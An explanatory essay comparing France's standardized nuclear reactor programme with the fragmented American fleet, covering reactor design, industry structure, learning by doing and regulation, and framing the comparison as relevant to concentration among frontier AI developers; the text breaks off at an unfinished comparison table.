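# France's standardized nuclear fleet and the fragmented American fleet, and what the comparison suggests for frontier AI

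## How a reactor fleet is ordered, built and overseen

A nuclear power reactor uses the heat of splitting atoms to boil water. France and the United States both built many reactors, starting from much the same American technology, but organised the work very differently. From the 1970s to 1999, France built 58 reactors in a handful of repeated series for one state-owned electricity company, EDF. In the United States, dozens of electricity companies bought reactors from four suppliers, and most of the plants were one-offs. The two fleets therefore offer a rare chance to examine whether a technology that can fail badly becomes safer, or spreads faster, when few organisations make it. The same question now applies to frontier AI, where a small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose models.

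For a long time, the belief that standardization makes nuclear plants safer was stronger than the evidence for it. Standardization means building and running many plants to the same design and procedures. *Nuclear Powerplant Standardization* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1981) advised Congress on whether American reactors should become more alike. The agency found a widespread feeling in the industry that standardization improved safety, but no figures that demonstrated it. It accepted the benefit on common-sense grounds, but warned that a single national design could bring enough shared risk and institutional upheaval to outweigh the gain.

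### Inside the plant

Nearly all the reactors in both fleets are light water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel. The fuel is uranium dioxide, in small pellets that fill metal rods about twelve feet long. Bundles of these rods form the core, which sits inside a thick steel vessel. When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, it splits and releases heat and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them into the core stops the chain reaction.

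A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of the split atoms continue to decay. At first, this decay heat is several per cent of the heat the reactor produces at full power. That is enough to damage the fuel if nothing carries it away, according to the *Reactor Concepts Manual*, a training text of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Much of a plant's safety equipment exists to remove decay heat.

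In a pressurized water reactor, pumps drive water through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling. The hot water then flows through tubes in a steam generator and boils a separate supply of water outside them, producing the steam that turns the turbine. The reactor vessel, pumps, steam generators and connecting pipes make up the primary circuit. It has two to four loops, each with a "hot leg" that carries water away from the vessel and a "cold leg" that brings it back. Any hole in the primary circuit lets cooling water escape.

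The circuit is often weakest where something opens it, passes through its wall or joins it. The top of the vessel is a removable steel dome, the vessel head, which workers lift off to change the fuel. According to the Encyclopedia of the Environment, the mechanisms that raise and lower the control rods sit on this head. Their shafts pass through it, so the head has dozens of holes, each with a metal tube welded into it. Engineers call these tubes penetrations, or nozzles, and a crack in one can let primary water seep out onto the head.

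The pressurizer, a tank with water at the bottom and steam at the top, controls the pressure in the circuit. Electric heaters raise the pressure and a spray of cooler water lowers it. If the pressure still rises too far, a relief valve opens and lets steam out into a holding tank. If the valve then sticks open, the circuit keeps leaking.

The plant has emergency injection lines in case the primary circuit leaks. Pumps that can run on diesel power force cool water into the circuit, with boron added to absorb neutrons. The high-pressure and low-pressure systems are separate because a small leak leaves the circuit at high pressure, while a large one empties it quickly. Some of these lines join the cold leg, so a crack in one near the joint could itself leak water from the primary circuit. On the turbine side, a standby system called auxiliary feedwater supplies the steam generators if the main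 pumps stop, so they can keep removing decay heat.

In a boiling water reactor, water boils inside the vessel and the steam goes straight to the turbine, so no steam generator is needed. The control rods enter from below, which leaves the vessel head free of rod mechanisms. General Electric sold this type in the United States, while all 58 reactors of the French programme are pressurized water reactors.

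### Who does what

The operator owns and runs a reactor and is responsible for its safety. In the United States, operators are electricity companies, or utilities. The reactor vendor designs and supplies the reactor and its primary circuit, which the Office of Technology Assessment put at only about a tenth of the investment in a plant. An architect-engineer designs the rest, including the feedwater and steam systems, the control room and the containment (the building meant to hold in radioactive material if the primary circuit fails), and often manages construction. A regulator licenses the plant and can order changes to it.

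An American order typically began with a utility hiring an architect-engineer to compare costs. The utility then took fixed-price bids from reactor vendors and chose one. It paid the architect-engineer and the construction company their costs plus a fee, since nobody could predict how much work there would be. For some years, builders commonly started construction with about 15 per cent of the design complete. The regulator gave permission to build based on a preliminary design, but gave permission to operate only on the final one. The process took around twelve years, and safety rules changed during that time.

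Other countries divided the work differently. Lester and Crocker (1987), in *The Economic Organization of Nuclear Plant Projects*, compared West Germany, Japan and France, largely from interviews with the companies. A spokesman for Kraftwerk Union (KWU), the West German vendor, told them that a pressurized water plant has more than 60,000 design interfaces, points where the design of one part has to fit that of another. If different companies are responsible for the two parts, they have to negotiate every change, whereas a manager can order the change if one company is responsible for both. Lester and Crocker therefore argue that the case for combining the roles in one company gets stronger as regulations and requirements become less predictable. Combining them also weakens competition, because few firms can bid for a whole plant, and weakens incentives, because salaried engineers gain less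 from cutting costs than a contractor on a fixed price does.

West German utilities bought at least 90 per cent of each plant, by value, from KWU in one contract. EDF acted as its own architect-engineer and signed several hundred contracts itself. Both arrangements made one company responsible for coordination, the vendor in West Germany and the operator in France.

Regulators also affect how similar the plants are. West German law required a plant to meet the state of the art at every licensing stage, and a project could have as many as 22 stages. As a result, the designs of plants under construction in the late 1970s changed many times.

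### Few operators, few vendors, few designs

Concentration means a small number of producers, but in a reactor fleet the word could refer to operators, vendors or designs. France had one operator, one vendor and few designs, but each of these can vary independently of the others.

A single vendor can sell many designs. Westinghouse built American plants with two, three and four loops, with outputs from about 500 to 1,250 megawatts. Plants with reactors from the same vendor also differed in their auxiliary feedwater systems, which the Office of Technology Assessment listed for a group of Combustion Engineering plants. Bechtel was the architect-engineer at four of the sites, but no two of those four had the same system. Palisades had one steam-driven and one motor-driven pump, which the staff started by hand. The second unit at Arkansas Nuclear One had the same pair, but with more capacity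 and automatic starting. Calvert Cliffs had two steam-driven pumps for each reactor, and the second unit at Millstone had one steam-driven pump and two motor-driven ones. These differences matter for safety. When the NRC assessed 33 auxiliary feedwater systems across the industry, it found that their likelihood of failing when the main pumps stopped varied widely.

Separate owners can also share one design, as several American utilities did in the 1970s when they formed a group called SNUPPS to buy a common plant from Westinghouse and Bechtel. A record from the time, *Standardized nuclear unit power plant system*, lists five utilities and five planned reactors at four sites. The buildings and systems that mattered most for safety were identical, and the NRC sent the group about 150 questions per reactor, against an average of 700 for a custom plant. Davis (2015), in *SNUPPS*, credits the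 utilities with streamlining engineering and ordering without giving up quality. The participants said their plants would be about 10 per cent cheaper than custom ones, but no hard data supported that figure in 1981, and only two of the reactors, Callaway and Wolf Creek, ever ran.

Having a sole vendor does not guarantee a standard design. West Germany's KWU had no domestic rival, but it did not introduce its standardized plant, the Convoy, until the early 1980s, after a series of projects for different owners.

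Even a single operator may fail to repeat its own design when it tries to. Duke Power, a utility in the Carolinas, intended the decay heat systems of its two Catawba reactors to match those at its earlier McGuire plant. The US Environmental Protection Agency then required cooling towers at Catawba, which led to larger heat exchangers and reduced the expected output from 1,180 to 1,145 megawatts. The NRC separately asked for an extra connection to the primary circuit, and industry standards for pumps and valves had changed in the meantime.

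Standardization is a matter of degree, and the American fleet was more standardized than its reputation suggests. The American Nuclear Society calls it a myth that every American plant was unique, because architect-engineers such as Stone & Webster reused standard drawings and adapted them to each customer and site.

The distinction matters because having few operators, few vendors or few designs should each have a different effect. With few operators, news of a fault has to pass between fewer companies. A vendor with a large share of the orders can keep the same factories and engineers busy for longer. With few designs, what engineers find at one plant is more likely to apply at the next. It is hard to tell from the combined result which of these produced it. For example, the US Navy under Admiral Hyman Rickover ran 125 nuclear-powered ships with standard training and procedures, and the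 Office of Technology Assessment attributed its safety record both to strong central control and to the attention engineers could give to a small number of designs. Rickover wanted civilian plants to be more alike, but not identical. The Navy had several designs, to suit different kinds of ship and to take in new technology.

### What counts as learning

The main economic argument for having few producers is learning by doing, the improvement that comes from practice. Its best-known form comes from aircraft. In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright found that the labour needed for the Nth airframe followed a simple rule:

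hours for the Nth airframe = b × N^(−1/3)

Here b is the number of hours the first airframe takes. Every doubling of N cuts the hours by about 21 per cent, so the eighth airframe takes half as long as the first and the sixty-fourth a quarter as long. If customers want 64 airframes, a single firm that builds them all gets down to a quarter of its starting hours, while eight firms that build eight each and share no knowledge only get down to half.

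This arithmetic overstates the benefit of concentration, because it assumes that experience never passes between firms and that the product stays the same. How much builders learn from repetition is also disputed. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who brought learning by doing into economic theory in 1962, concluded that people learn by solving new problems and not by repeating old ones, according to SFI Press' *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics*. On that view, builders would learn less and less from a long series of identical reactors, while a varied fleet would present more new problems but leave fewer people with experience of each.

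Learning to build reactors should reduce both construction time, measured in months from the start of construction to the first grid connection, and overnight cost, which is the cost per kilowatt if the plant were built in one night and accrued no interest. Good evidence of learning would be the same builders finishing later units faster and at lower cost, after adjusting for size, site and new safety rules. A fall in cost alone proves little, since materials may have become cheaper. A rise in cost, which economists call negative learning, doesn't prove that the builders learned nothing, because they may have become more skilled while regulators required more.

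As operators learn to run a reactor, its output improves. This is usually measured by the capacity factor, the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. *The effects of learning by doing on nuclear plant operating reliability* (Joskow and Rozanski, 1977) was an early study of the subject. *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing in Nuclear Power* (Lester and McCabe, 1993) later compared France with the United States and found that the structure of the industry strongly influenced how much operators gained from experience. The best test is whether a year of running one reactor improves performance at others, and whether the improvement is greater when they share a site or a design. Raw capacity factors can mislead, however, because they also reflect demand. EDF has so much nuclear capacity that it turns reactors down when demand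 falls, and the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in France* gives this as the reason for a French capacity factor of only about 70 per cent. A fair comparison has to separate these reductions from the hours when a plant could not run.

Learning from faults is harder to measure. Serious accidents are too rare for their number to be a good basis for comparing industry structures. Better evidence comes from tracing when staff at one plant first found a fault, when other operators heard of it, when they inspected their own reactors, and whether it recurred anywhere. Engineers analyse an event at one plant and act on it at others, a routine the industry calls experience feedback.

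French officials counted the transfer of experience from unit to unit among the main advantages of standardization, in a list that the Office of Technology Assessment reproduced. The first drawback they listed was that a problem in one unit can spread through the series and force expensive redesign. A generic defect is a fault that comes from a shared design, part or process. If it makes several reactors fail in the same way for the same reason, the result is a correlated failure. Judging how well a fleet learns from faults therefore requires knowing both how many plants had the defect to begin with and how many acted on a warning in time.

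## The French programme: one operator, one vendor, six series

France settled on a single type of reactor and a single vendor between 1969 and 1975, after a long dispute between two state bodies and then a contest between two industrial groups.

### The choice of reactor

After the Second World War, left-wing politicians and followers of Charles de Gaulle both blamed private industry for much of France's weakness and wanted the state to direct reconstruction, according to the historian Gabrielle Hecht's *Political Designs*. The government set up an atomic energy commission, the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), in 1945. A year later it created EDF to take over some 1,400 electricity companies. Neither body could build a nuclear programme without the other, but the CEA wanted plutonium for weapons and a French technology, while EDF wanted cheap electricity.

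Chalmers explains in *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité* why the CEA settled on the gas-graphite reactor. Light water reactors need enriched uranium, which contains more of the easily split kind of atom than natural uranium does, and France had no enrichment plant. A gas-graphite reactor runs on natural uranium, and its operators can remove single fuel rods while it is running, which is useful for harvesting weapons-grade plutonium. EDF built six of these reactors, the largest of 540 megawatts.

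EDF learned about pressurized water reactors by building them with Belgian utilities, at Chooz in the Ardennes and then at Tihange in Belgium. Philippe Boulin, who had run the reactor builder Framatome, recalled in *L'aventure nucléaire en France* (2000) that these border projects let EDF gain experience with enriched uranium while national policy still bound it to natural uranium. The Empain-Schneider industrial group had founded Framatome in 1958 to build reactors under licence from Westinghouse. Framatome won the Chooz order, which Boulin reckoned put it ten years ahead of its French rivals.

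From 1965, Westinghouse promoted its reactors around the world, and a joint committee of the CEA and EDF spent two years studying American designs. EDF concluded that a pressurized water plant would be about 20 per cent cheaper than a gas-graphite one, even after paying for enrichment. The CEA contested the figures. In 1969, EDF workers went on strike to defend the French reactor because they feared for their jobs. De Gaulle had insisted on a French design, but he left office that year, and in November his successor, Georges Pompidou, decided to abandon gas-graphite. Rémy Carle, a former deputy head of EDF, wrote in 1998 that EDF thought France could not sustain its own technology alone, and that attempts to share gas-graphite with Britain or West Germany had failed.

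### Two suppliers, then one

In 1970, EDF asked for bids for its first large light water plant, at Fessenheim on the Rhine. The main bidders were Framatome and the Compagnie générale d'électricité (CGE), a large electrical group with a licence from General Electric for boiling water reactors. Boulin said that Framatome decided to quote the price of a reactor in a series, without the usual margin for a prototype. Four managers each wrote down a figure, and the average was 242 million francs. CGE asked for 360 million. Boulin later heard that CGE's estimator had started from about 270 million, and that each level of management had added 5 to 10 per cent as a safety margin before the chairman rounded the total up. This account comes from the winning side, but the gap between the bids shows how much EDF could save by asking two companies.

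EDF kept the contest going for another five years. In 1974, it ordered 16 reactors from Framatome, with an option on four more. A few days later it ordered two boiling water reactors from CGE, with an option on six more, because it did not want to depend on one supplier. Running two technologies was expensive, so EDF suggested that CGE join the French branch of Babcock, which had its own pressurized water design. That would have given Framatome a powerful competitor with a similar product. According to Boulin, General Electric then threatened to cancel CGE's other licences, for turbines and generators, if CGE gave up boiling water reactors. CGE kept the boiling water design but asked for 15 to 20 per cent more, and EDF refused.

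On the night of 4 August 1975, Framatome and CGE agreed that CGE would leave the light water business in return for concessions on turbines and generators for export plants. Carle instead says the boiling water orders ended because CGE could not show it had the industrial capacity to build the reactors. Both explanations may be true, since a company unsure of its capacity has good reason to ask for more money.

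The CEA had also been promoting its own pressurized water reactor, derived from the one in French submarines. Marcel Boiteux, who ran EDF at the time, said in a comment on Boulin's talk that EDF nearly had to commit to this second design. The 1973 oil crisis ended the idea because there was no time to develop the design. In 1975 the CEA instead bought 30 per cent of Framatome from Westinghouse, which had held 45 per cent. Westinghouse sold the rest of its stake in 1978, and the licence ended in 1981.

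Without a rival bidder, EDF had to control Framatome's prices in other ways. Boulin said that EDF could check how its money was spent because it knew Framatome's accounts. Boiteux added that EDF could order fewer reactors if the price rose. Boulin also argued that one supplier of the right size was better than two that would have been too small to be efficient. Both men were defending a monopoly they had built, but it came after competition had produced a low price and a supplier that had proved itself at Chooz.

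The programme also benefited from designs that others had developed. Fessenheim followed Beaver Valley, a Westinghouse plant in Pennsylvania. Later 900-megawatt reactors followed North Anna in Virginia, and the first 1,300-megawatt ones followed South Texas. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, considers the decision to standardize on well-tested American reactors the most influential one for the programme's success. This overstates how well tested they were, because France could draw on years of American design work but very little experience of running reactors that large. Smaller pressurized water reactors had run since 1957, but Boulin recalled that no plant in the world was operating at Tihange's scale when it was ordered. Beaver Valley dates from 1976, only a year before Fessenheim first supplied the grid.

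### The Messmer plan

The programme began before the oil crisis. EDF started six pressurized water reactors between 1970 and 1973, at Fessenheim and Bugey, and the government told it to prepare for one or two new reactors a year, according to Institut Molinari's *Pourquoi la France doit absolument pérenniser son choix historique* (2025). Oil prices jumped in October 1973, when France imported more than three-quarters of its energy. On 6 March 1974, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a plan to order about 13 gigawatts of reactors within two years.

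Accounts of the plan give the number of reactors as 6, 13 or 16, because they count different things. According to the 1975 newspaper report *Plea for Moratorium: French Atomic Power Plan Produces Much Opposition*, Messmer announced 13 plants on which work would start in 1974 and 1975. A French Sénat budget report from late 1974 breaks this down into six units that EDF could commit to in 1974 and seven in 1975, each of about 1,000 megawatts, for a total of 13 gigawatts. Grubler's figure of six units ordered in 1974 matches the first year of that authorization. The 16 are the firm orders in EDF's contract with Framatome, which ran beyond 1975. In *EDF et la production nucléaire*, Dupraz and Joudon (2007) describe the Messmer plan as 16 identical reactors of 900 megawatts.

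EDF planned another ten 900-megawatt units in 1976, bringing the total from 16 to 26, but it eventually built 28 in these two rounds. The two extra units may have replaced the two boiling water reactors from CGE, since the numbers match.

Those involved disagree about who chose the pace. Boulin said Framatome had written to the prime minister promising that it could build six reactors a year, and that this weighed heavily in the decision. Boiteux said EDF had named six as the most it could possibly manage, without believing in it, and that Messmer and his advisers made it the target. *La survie de l'industrie française de production d'électricité* (2019), published by the industry newsletter Géopolitique de l'Électricité, adds that engineers had to explain to the government in 1974 that the pace it wanted was too fast, and got it reduced.

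A bulk order gave manufacturers a reason to invest. Framatome had been building about one reactor a year. To build five or six a year, it committed more than 3 billion francs (in 2000 prices), as much as it would have spent in five years at its earlier rate. It built a 30,000-square-metre factory at Chalon and hired nuclear engineers from the rivals that had dropped out. EDF retrained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of staff from its coal and oil plants. It usually built two or four identical reactors at one site so that crews could move from one to the next.

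All this depended on a single customer placing an order large enough to fill the factories for years. It also meant that EDF bought in quantity before it had much experience to learn from. When it ordered 16 reactors in 1974, none of the six ordered earlier had produced any electricity.

### Six series and a rule against changes

EDF built the 58 reactors in six series. The table uses Grubler's data.

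| Series | Units | Size of each (megawatts) | Built | Mean construction time (months) | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 1971–1979 | 63 | Westinghouse licence |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 1974–1985 | 65 | As CP0 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 1976–1987 | 67 | As CP1 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | 1977–1986 | 78 | Larger, Westinghouse licence |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 1979–1993 | 90 | P4 with more French engineering |
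| N4 | 4 | 1,500 | 1984–1999 | 126 | New French design |

The 34 smaller reactors took an average of 65 months each to build, and the 24 larger ones took 92. Within the 900-megawatt class, construction times barely changed from one series to the next, although the designs were very similar. The French nuclear regulator, ASNR, even groups the CP1 and CP2 series as a single type, CPY. This type includes 28 reactors, nearly half of the fleet, so a generic defect could affect all 28 at once.

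Keeping a series uniform took discipline, because engineers always see things they could improve. Boiteux explained the rule in a remark translated in Grubler's 2009 study. When an engineer at EDF or Framatome had a good idea, EDF recorded it and saved it for the next series. For reactors already under way, the rule was "we change nothing". Manufacturers could then keep making the same parts, and safety experts did not have to review a new design for each plant.

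The rule had exceptions. Dupraz and Joudon, both EDF executives, say that the company made some modifications during construction without missing its deadlines, including those that followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. The rule also meant that reactors in the current series kept any weakness that a filed idea would have removed, at least until EDF decided to modify them.

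The freeze made repetition possible, but the speed of the programme left EDF little time to learn between series. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, dates the first grid connections of CP0 reactors to 1977. By then EDF had already programmed CP2 and launched the first P4 reactor, at Paluel. Apart from the lessons of Chooz and Tihange, the designers of these series could use experience from building the earlier reactors but almost none from running them.

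EDF moved to 1,300 megawatts mainly because it expected larger reactors to produce cheaper electricity. The next two changes were meant to satisfy equipment makers, who wanted more French parts, and the CEA, which wanted a design free of the American licence and a return to its old role as the country's leading reactor developer. Grubler (2012) argues in *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* that these aims drove the design changes much more than safety did, and that EDF gave in to them in P'4 and above all in N4, which ran into serious technical trouble. He links EDF's loss of discipline to the departure of Boiteux, who stepped down as chief executive in 1979 and as chairman in 1987. The cost per kilowatt also rose.

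Construction also slowed because EDF, once it was clear that France had ordered too many reactors, spread the remaining work over more years to preserve jobs and skills. The later series were larger and less familiar as well, so their longer construction times cannot be attributed to any one of these changes.

### EDF as its own architect-engineer

EDF, which enforced the freeze, also designed and managed the plants. It had chosen to be its own architect-engineer in 1946, when it set up an Equipment Directorate to build dams and conventional power stations. The directorate divided each plant into many contracts, wrote the calls for tender and inspected parts in the factories. As many as two hundred firms could be working on a site at once, and the directorate's engineers kept the closest watch on suppliers whose delays would hold up everyone else. Boiteux boasted that EDF's control of quality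 and cost extended to the food in the site canteens.

Grubler finds support for this arrangement in American data. In a 1996 statistical study of American reactor costs, the economist Mark McCabe separated learning by utilities from learning by their architect-engineers and builders. He found less learning where work was spread among more utilities and builders, and where contracts paid builders their costs plus a fee. EDF was both utility and architect-engineer and had thousands of engineers, so what it learned at one site stayed in the company and could be used at the next.

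This advantage came from having one operator that did its own engineering. A single operator could instead have bought its plants ready-made. Framatome disliked the arrangement, according to Chalmers. Jean-Noël Lhuillier, who had worked at Framatome, described constant fights over where Framatome's responsibilities ended, including in fuel, maintenance and engineering. Having few companies meant fewer boundaries between them, but it did not settle who should control which work.

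### Regulators and engineers

The French regulators were close to the companies they oversaw. Mangeon and Pallez (2018), in *Supplely regulating nuclear risks*, studied about 300 documents on French nuclear safety between 1960 and 1985, many of them from the archives of EDF, Framatome and the public safety institute. They found a "small world" of experts who had attended the same schools, moved between the same organisations and preferred to settle disputes by discussion, a method foreign observers called "French cooking".

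The government created a safety authority, the SCSIN, within the Ministry of Industry in 1973, with offices on a CEA site at Saclay. From 1976, the technical experts who advised it worked at the IPSN, an institute inside the CEA. The CEA had bought 30 per cent of Framatome in 1975, so it both employed the safety experts and owned part of the company whose reactors they reviewed. The Permanent Group, an advisory committee drawn from the authority, the ministries, public experts and industry, examined the safety report for each plant.

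In July 1977 the ministry wrote to EDF recommending that each reactor have at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing unacceptable consequences. EDF replied in October that the recommendation was premature and not well founded. In March 1978 the ministry answered that its figures were only orders of magnitude, and the limit became a guide for technical judgement.

France had few written safety rules. By the mid-1980s, its safety authority had issued around thirty basic rules, which EDF and the CEA had drafted, while the American regulator had published nearly a hundred guides by the end of the 1970s. French officials thought the Americans had gone too far, too fast, and wanted to avoid slowing construction. But when the South African utility ESKOM considered buying French reactors in the 1970s, it complained that the national rules behind the offer were weak. In 1978, EDF and Framatome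 wrote down their design and construction practices, largely to help with exports.

Shared training strengthened these ties. The best graduates of France's elite engineering schools enter state bodies known as corps. Corps des Mines members were common in government and at the CEA, and Corps des Ponts members in EDF's construction departments. These groups had only a few hundred members, who often moved between institutions on secondment. Grubler credits them with coordinating the programme, but he found no documented case between 1970 and 1999 in which the regulators acted truly independently of the government, EDF and the CEA. His finding is probably too strong for the 1990s, since Mangeon and Pallez report that André-Claude Lacoste, who became head of the safety authority in 1993, sometimes made problems public to put pressure on EDF.

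Stable rules and easy contact between experts helped keep construction fast, but they also meant that few people outside the industry could have caught a mistake the insiders shared. This is a particular weakness for a single operator with many similar reactors, because a wrong judgement about one design applies to every unit in the series.

The separation came late. In 2002 the government moved the CEA's safety experts into an independent institute, the IRSN. In 2006 Parliament made the safety authority an independent body, the ASN, seven years after the last of the 58 reactors first supplied the grid. In 2008 the ASN halted work for a few weeks at EDF's next reactor, at Flamanville. The ASN and the IRSN merged in 2025 to form today's ASNR. Experts and decision-makers now work for the same organisation again, as they do at the American NRC, but that organisation is separate from EDF, the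 CEA and the ministries.

### The price of a single plan

The programme relied on national forecasts of electricity demand that turned out to be far too high. In 1973, PEON, the government's advisory commission on nuclear electricity, expected France to use 400 terawatt-hours in 1985 and 750 in 2000. Actual consumption was 303 and 430, according to Global Chance, a group critical of French nuclear policy. The 1985 forecast was therefore about a third too high, and the 2000 forecast almost three-quarters too high. The oil crisis slowed economic growth while making nuclear power more attractive, and EDF kept ordering five or six reactors a year through the late 1970s.

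Global Chance says that EDF abandoned no orders, while other countries cancelled reactors. But the government cut planned orders from nine to six in 1982 and 1983, and later to about two a year. An internal review had found that France needed no more reactors to meet demand, but that a few would help preserve its industry and expertise. The country sold much of its surplus electricity abroad, typically about 77 terawatt-hours a year, and promoted electric heating, which went into two-thirds of new homes.

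EDF had to pay for the plants long before they earned anything. The state put in little money, so EDF borrowed. In November 1974, Senator Chauty reported in *Recherche scientifique, énergie atomique et informatique* that a Senate committee was worried about how the new programme would be financed. EDF's debt passed 100 billion francs around 1980, was nearly twice the company's annual turnover in the early 1980s, and reached about 230 billion francs by the end of the decade.

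Boiteux denied that nuclear power had made EDF borrow more heavily. By his figures, a nuclear plant cost twice as much to build as an oil-fired one, and a hydroelectric plant three times as much. EDF had previously built hydroelectric and oil plants in equal shares, so its average investment was about the same as before. His comparison is fair on the cost of each plant, but it omits the cost of having built too many.

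The public had little influence on any of these decisions. A National Assembly debate in May 1975 produced no opposition to the programme. Before he won the presidency in 1981, François Mitterrand had proposed a pause in new orders and a referendum. After the election, parliament debated the programme for two days, and the Assembly approved it by 331 votes to 67. The 67 who voted against it were objecting to a small reduction in the programme. Géopolitique de l'Électricité takes these votes as evidence of broad political support, but they do not show that members of parliament could examine what they were approving. At Boulin's talk, one participant recalled a former chairman of the Senate's energy committee saying that politicians could not find arguments to counter EDF's. Boiteux accepted that the company had been "in too easy a position", since it was hard to have a real debate with people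 who knew little about the subject.

Local people had few formal ways to object. When one community planned a vote in 1975 on whether to accept a plant, the prefect, the government's local representative, barred it from using the word "referendum". EDF did not have to assess the environmental impact of each site until the end of the 1970s. Opponents sued and demonstrated, and a protester died in clashes with police at the Creys-Malville site in 1977. Some opponents carried out about a hundred attacks between 1975 and 1980, and a bomb damaged Boiteux's flat. The courts eventually rejected the lawsuits, but EDF's chairman said in 1978 that the legal action had delayed construction by an average of two years.

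Lhuillier thought the industry had made this worse by hiding its own disagreements. EDF, the CEA and Framatome had argued fiercely in private, he wrote, and people might have accepted nuclear power more readily if they had been able to follow the arguments and take sides. Boulin replied that most of the disputes were too technical, and that the public would have seen only worrying disorder. The government also kept the reactors' actual costs secret until 2000, after EDF had connected the last of them to the grid.

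## The American fleet: many owners, four vendors, few repeated plants

Each American utility decided for itself whether to buy a reactor, which vendor to buy it from and which architect-engineer to hire. No single body could make these choices for the whole country, as the French government and EDF did for France in the 1970s. Most utilities that chose nuclear power ended up with only one or two reactors.

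### The rush to order

The vendors set off the wave of orders by selling about a dozen plants on turnkey terms in the early and mid-1960s. Under these contracts, the vendor delivered a complete plant at a fixed price and paid for any cost overrun. The vendors lost heavily and stopped offering these terms, but by then utilities had come to see reactors as an ordinary commercial product. From 1965 to 1973, utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year.

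The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) reports that utilities bought all the commercial reactors of that era between 1963 and 1975, but builders did not finish the first ones until 1968 and 1969. For the first few years, buyers therefore had almost no prices or operating records for comparing vendors and engineering firms. EDF ordered its reactors a few years later and could at least copy American designs.

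By 1980, American utilities had 179 reactors running, under construction or on order. The table uses figures from *Nuclear Powerplant Standardization*.

| Vendor | Running | Under construction | On order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | 27 | 38 | 3 | 68 |
| General Electric | 24 | 28 | 7 | 59 |
| Combustion Engineering | 8 | 15 | 6 | 29 |
| Babcock & Wilcox | 9 | 8 | 3 | 20 |
| Others | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
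| All | 71 | 89 | 19 | 179 |

Westinghouse alone had more reactors on this list than France ever built in its programme. The sociologist James Jasper writes in the magazine *Resources* that by 1974 each of the four vendors had received orders for 30 or more reactors, more than the whole French programme at the time. No American vendor produced a long series of identical plants, even though each had enough orders for one. Jasper's explanation is that the vendors competed by tailoring reactors to each utility instead of making them more cheaply.

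Ownership was much more scattered than supply. In the late 1980s, Jasper counted 50 utilities running just over 100 reactors. Commonwealth Edison of Chicago had twelve, Duke Power seven and Florida Power and Light four, while the other 47 utilities averaged fewer than two each. Jasper thought a handful of utilities ran their nuclear programmes very well, but too many treated a reactor as just another way to boil water. He wanted regulators to screen out the weak ones, and suggested forming companies solely to run reactors for groups of utilities, which is roughly what later mergers produced.

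### Why plants from one vendor came out different

By 1980, each vendor had settled on basically one reactor design, which changed little from order to order. Most of the variety came from the other nine-tenths of the plant. About a dozen architect-engineers were designing American nuclear plants, each with its own layout for the cooling, feedwater and steam systems. A firm's usual layout tended to suit reactors from the vendor it had worked with before and did not necessarily fit another vendor's.

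Plants also varied with their owners' preferences and their sites. Many utilities wanted a control room like the ones in their coal plants, so two identical reactors could have quite different controls. A plant in an earthquake zone needed stronger structures and equipment, and local weather could require a second containment building around the first.

The way utilities bought equipment also made it harder to repeat a design. To satisfy state regulators, utilities had to seek competitive bids for each plant's equipment outside the reactor vendor's package, so two plants built from similar drawings could end up with pumps and valves from different makers. The Office of Technology Assessment believed that the nuclear regulator could not approve one maker's pump as part of a standard design, because shutting out other qualified suppliers would violate antitrust law.

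Duke Power's Catawba plant, which was meant to copy McGuire, shows that repeating a design was hard even without most of these obstacles. Duke acted as its own architect-engineer and bought Westinghouse reactors for both plants. McGuire used once-through cooling, in which water passes through the plant once and returns to its source, but Duke was ordered to build cooling towers at Catawba. Towers cool less efficiently, and their fans use some of the plant's electricity. Catawba's condensers, which turn spent steam back into water, therefore received warmer water, and this changed the design of other systems, so the order affected much more than the towers.

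The extra connection to the primary circuit that the NRC requested improved safety. At McGuire, a single pipe supplied both duplicate systems for removing decay heat, so a fault in that pipe could disable both, while at Catawba each system got its own pipe. A strict freeze like EDF's would have kept the older arrangement until the next series. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that differences on this scale might still preserve some of the benefits of standardization.

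Builders introduced further differences on site. If a pipe ran into something the drawings did not show, or a part was unavailable, a subcontractor might make a small change under an engineer's supervision.

These differences made faults slower to fix across the fleet. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, some of the valves that seal off the containment in an emergency reopened when an operator reset the system. The NRC then asked utilities to check their reactors for the same weakness. A sample of the replies showed the problem at some reactors but not others, and each affected plant needed its own solution. The NRC's staff had to review every design separately, which took longer and left less time for each.

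### Measuring the difference

Lester and Crocker studied the nuclear industries of the United States, France, West Germany and Japan, and call the American one easily the most varied. The economists Paul David and Geoffrey Rothwell published two papers on standardization in 1996. One was about measuring it in the American and French industries. The other, *Standardization, diversity and learning*, was about how a country should balance standardization and diversity. Builders learn more from each repeat of a familiar design, but building different designs lets them find out which is better. David and Rothwell concluded that the lack of standardization in the American fleet had greatly increased construction costs.

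A common measure of variety is the sum of squared shares, which economists also use to judge how concentrated a market is:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here each s is the share of the fleet that belongs to one design, or to one company. If every reactor has the same design, H is 1. If a fleet is split evenly among n designs, H is 1/n. Dividing 1 by H therefore gives the number of equal-sized designs that would be as varied as the real fleet. For the six French series, the sum is:

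(6² + 18² + 10² + 8² + 12² + 4²) / 58² = 684 / 3,364 ≈ 0.20

This is equivalent to about five equal-sized designs. The same calculation for the American vendors in 1980, counting the "others" as one company, is:

(68² + 59² + 29² + 20² + 3²) / 179² = 9,355 / 32,041 ≈ 0.29

The American figure of 0.29 is higher than the French 0.20, but this doesn't show that the American fleet is more uniform, because the American figure is calculated by vendor and the French one by design. The next table compares the fleets on the same basis, again using the Office of Technology Assessment's figures for the United States. The number of equal-sized groups is in brackets.

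| What the shares count | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
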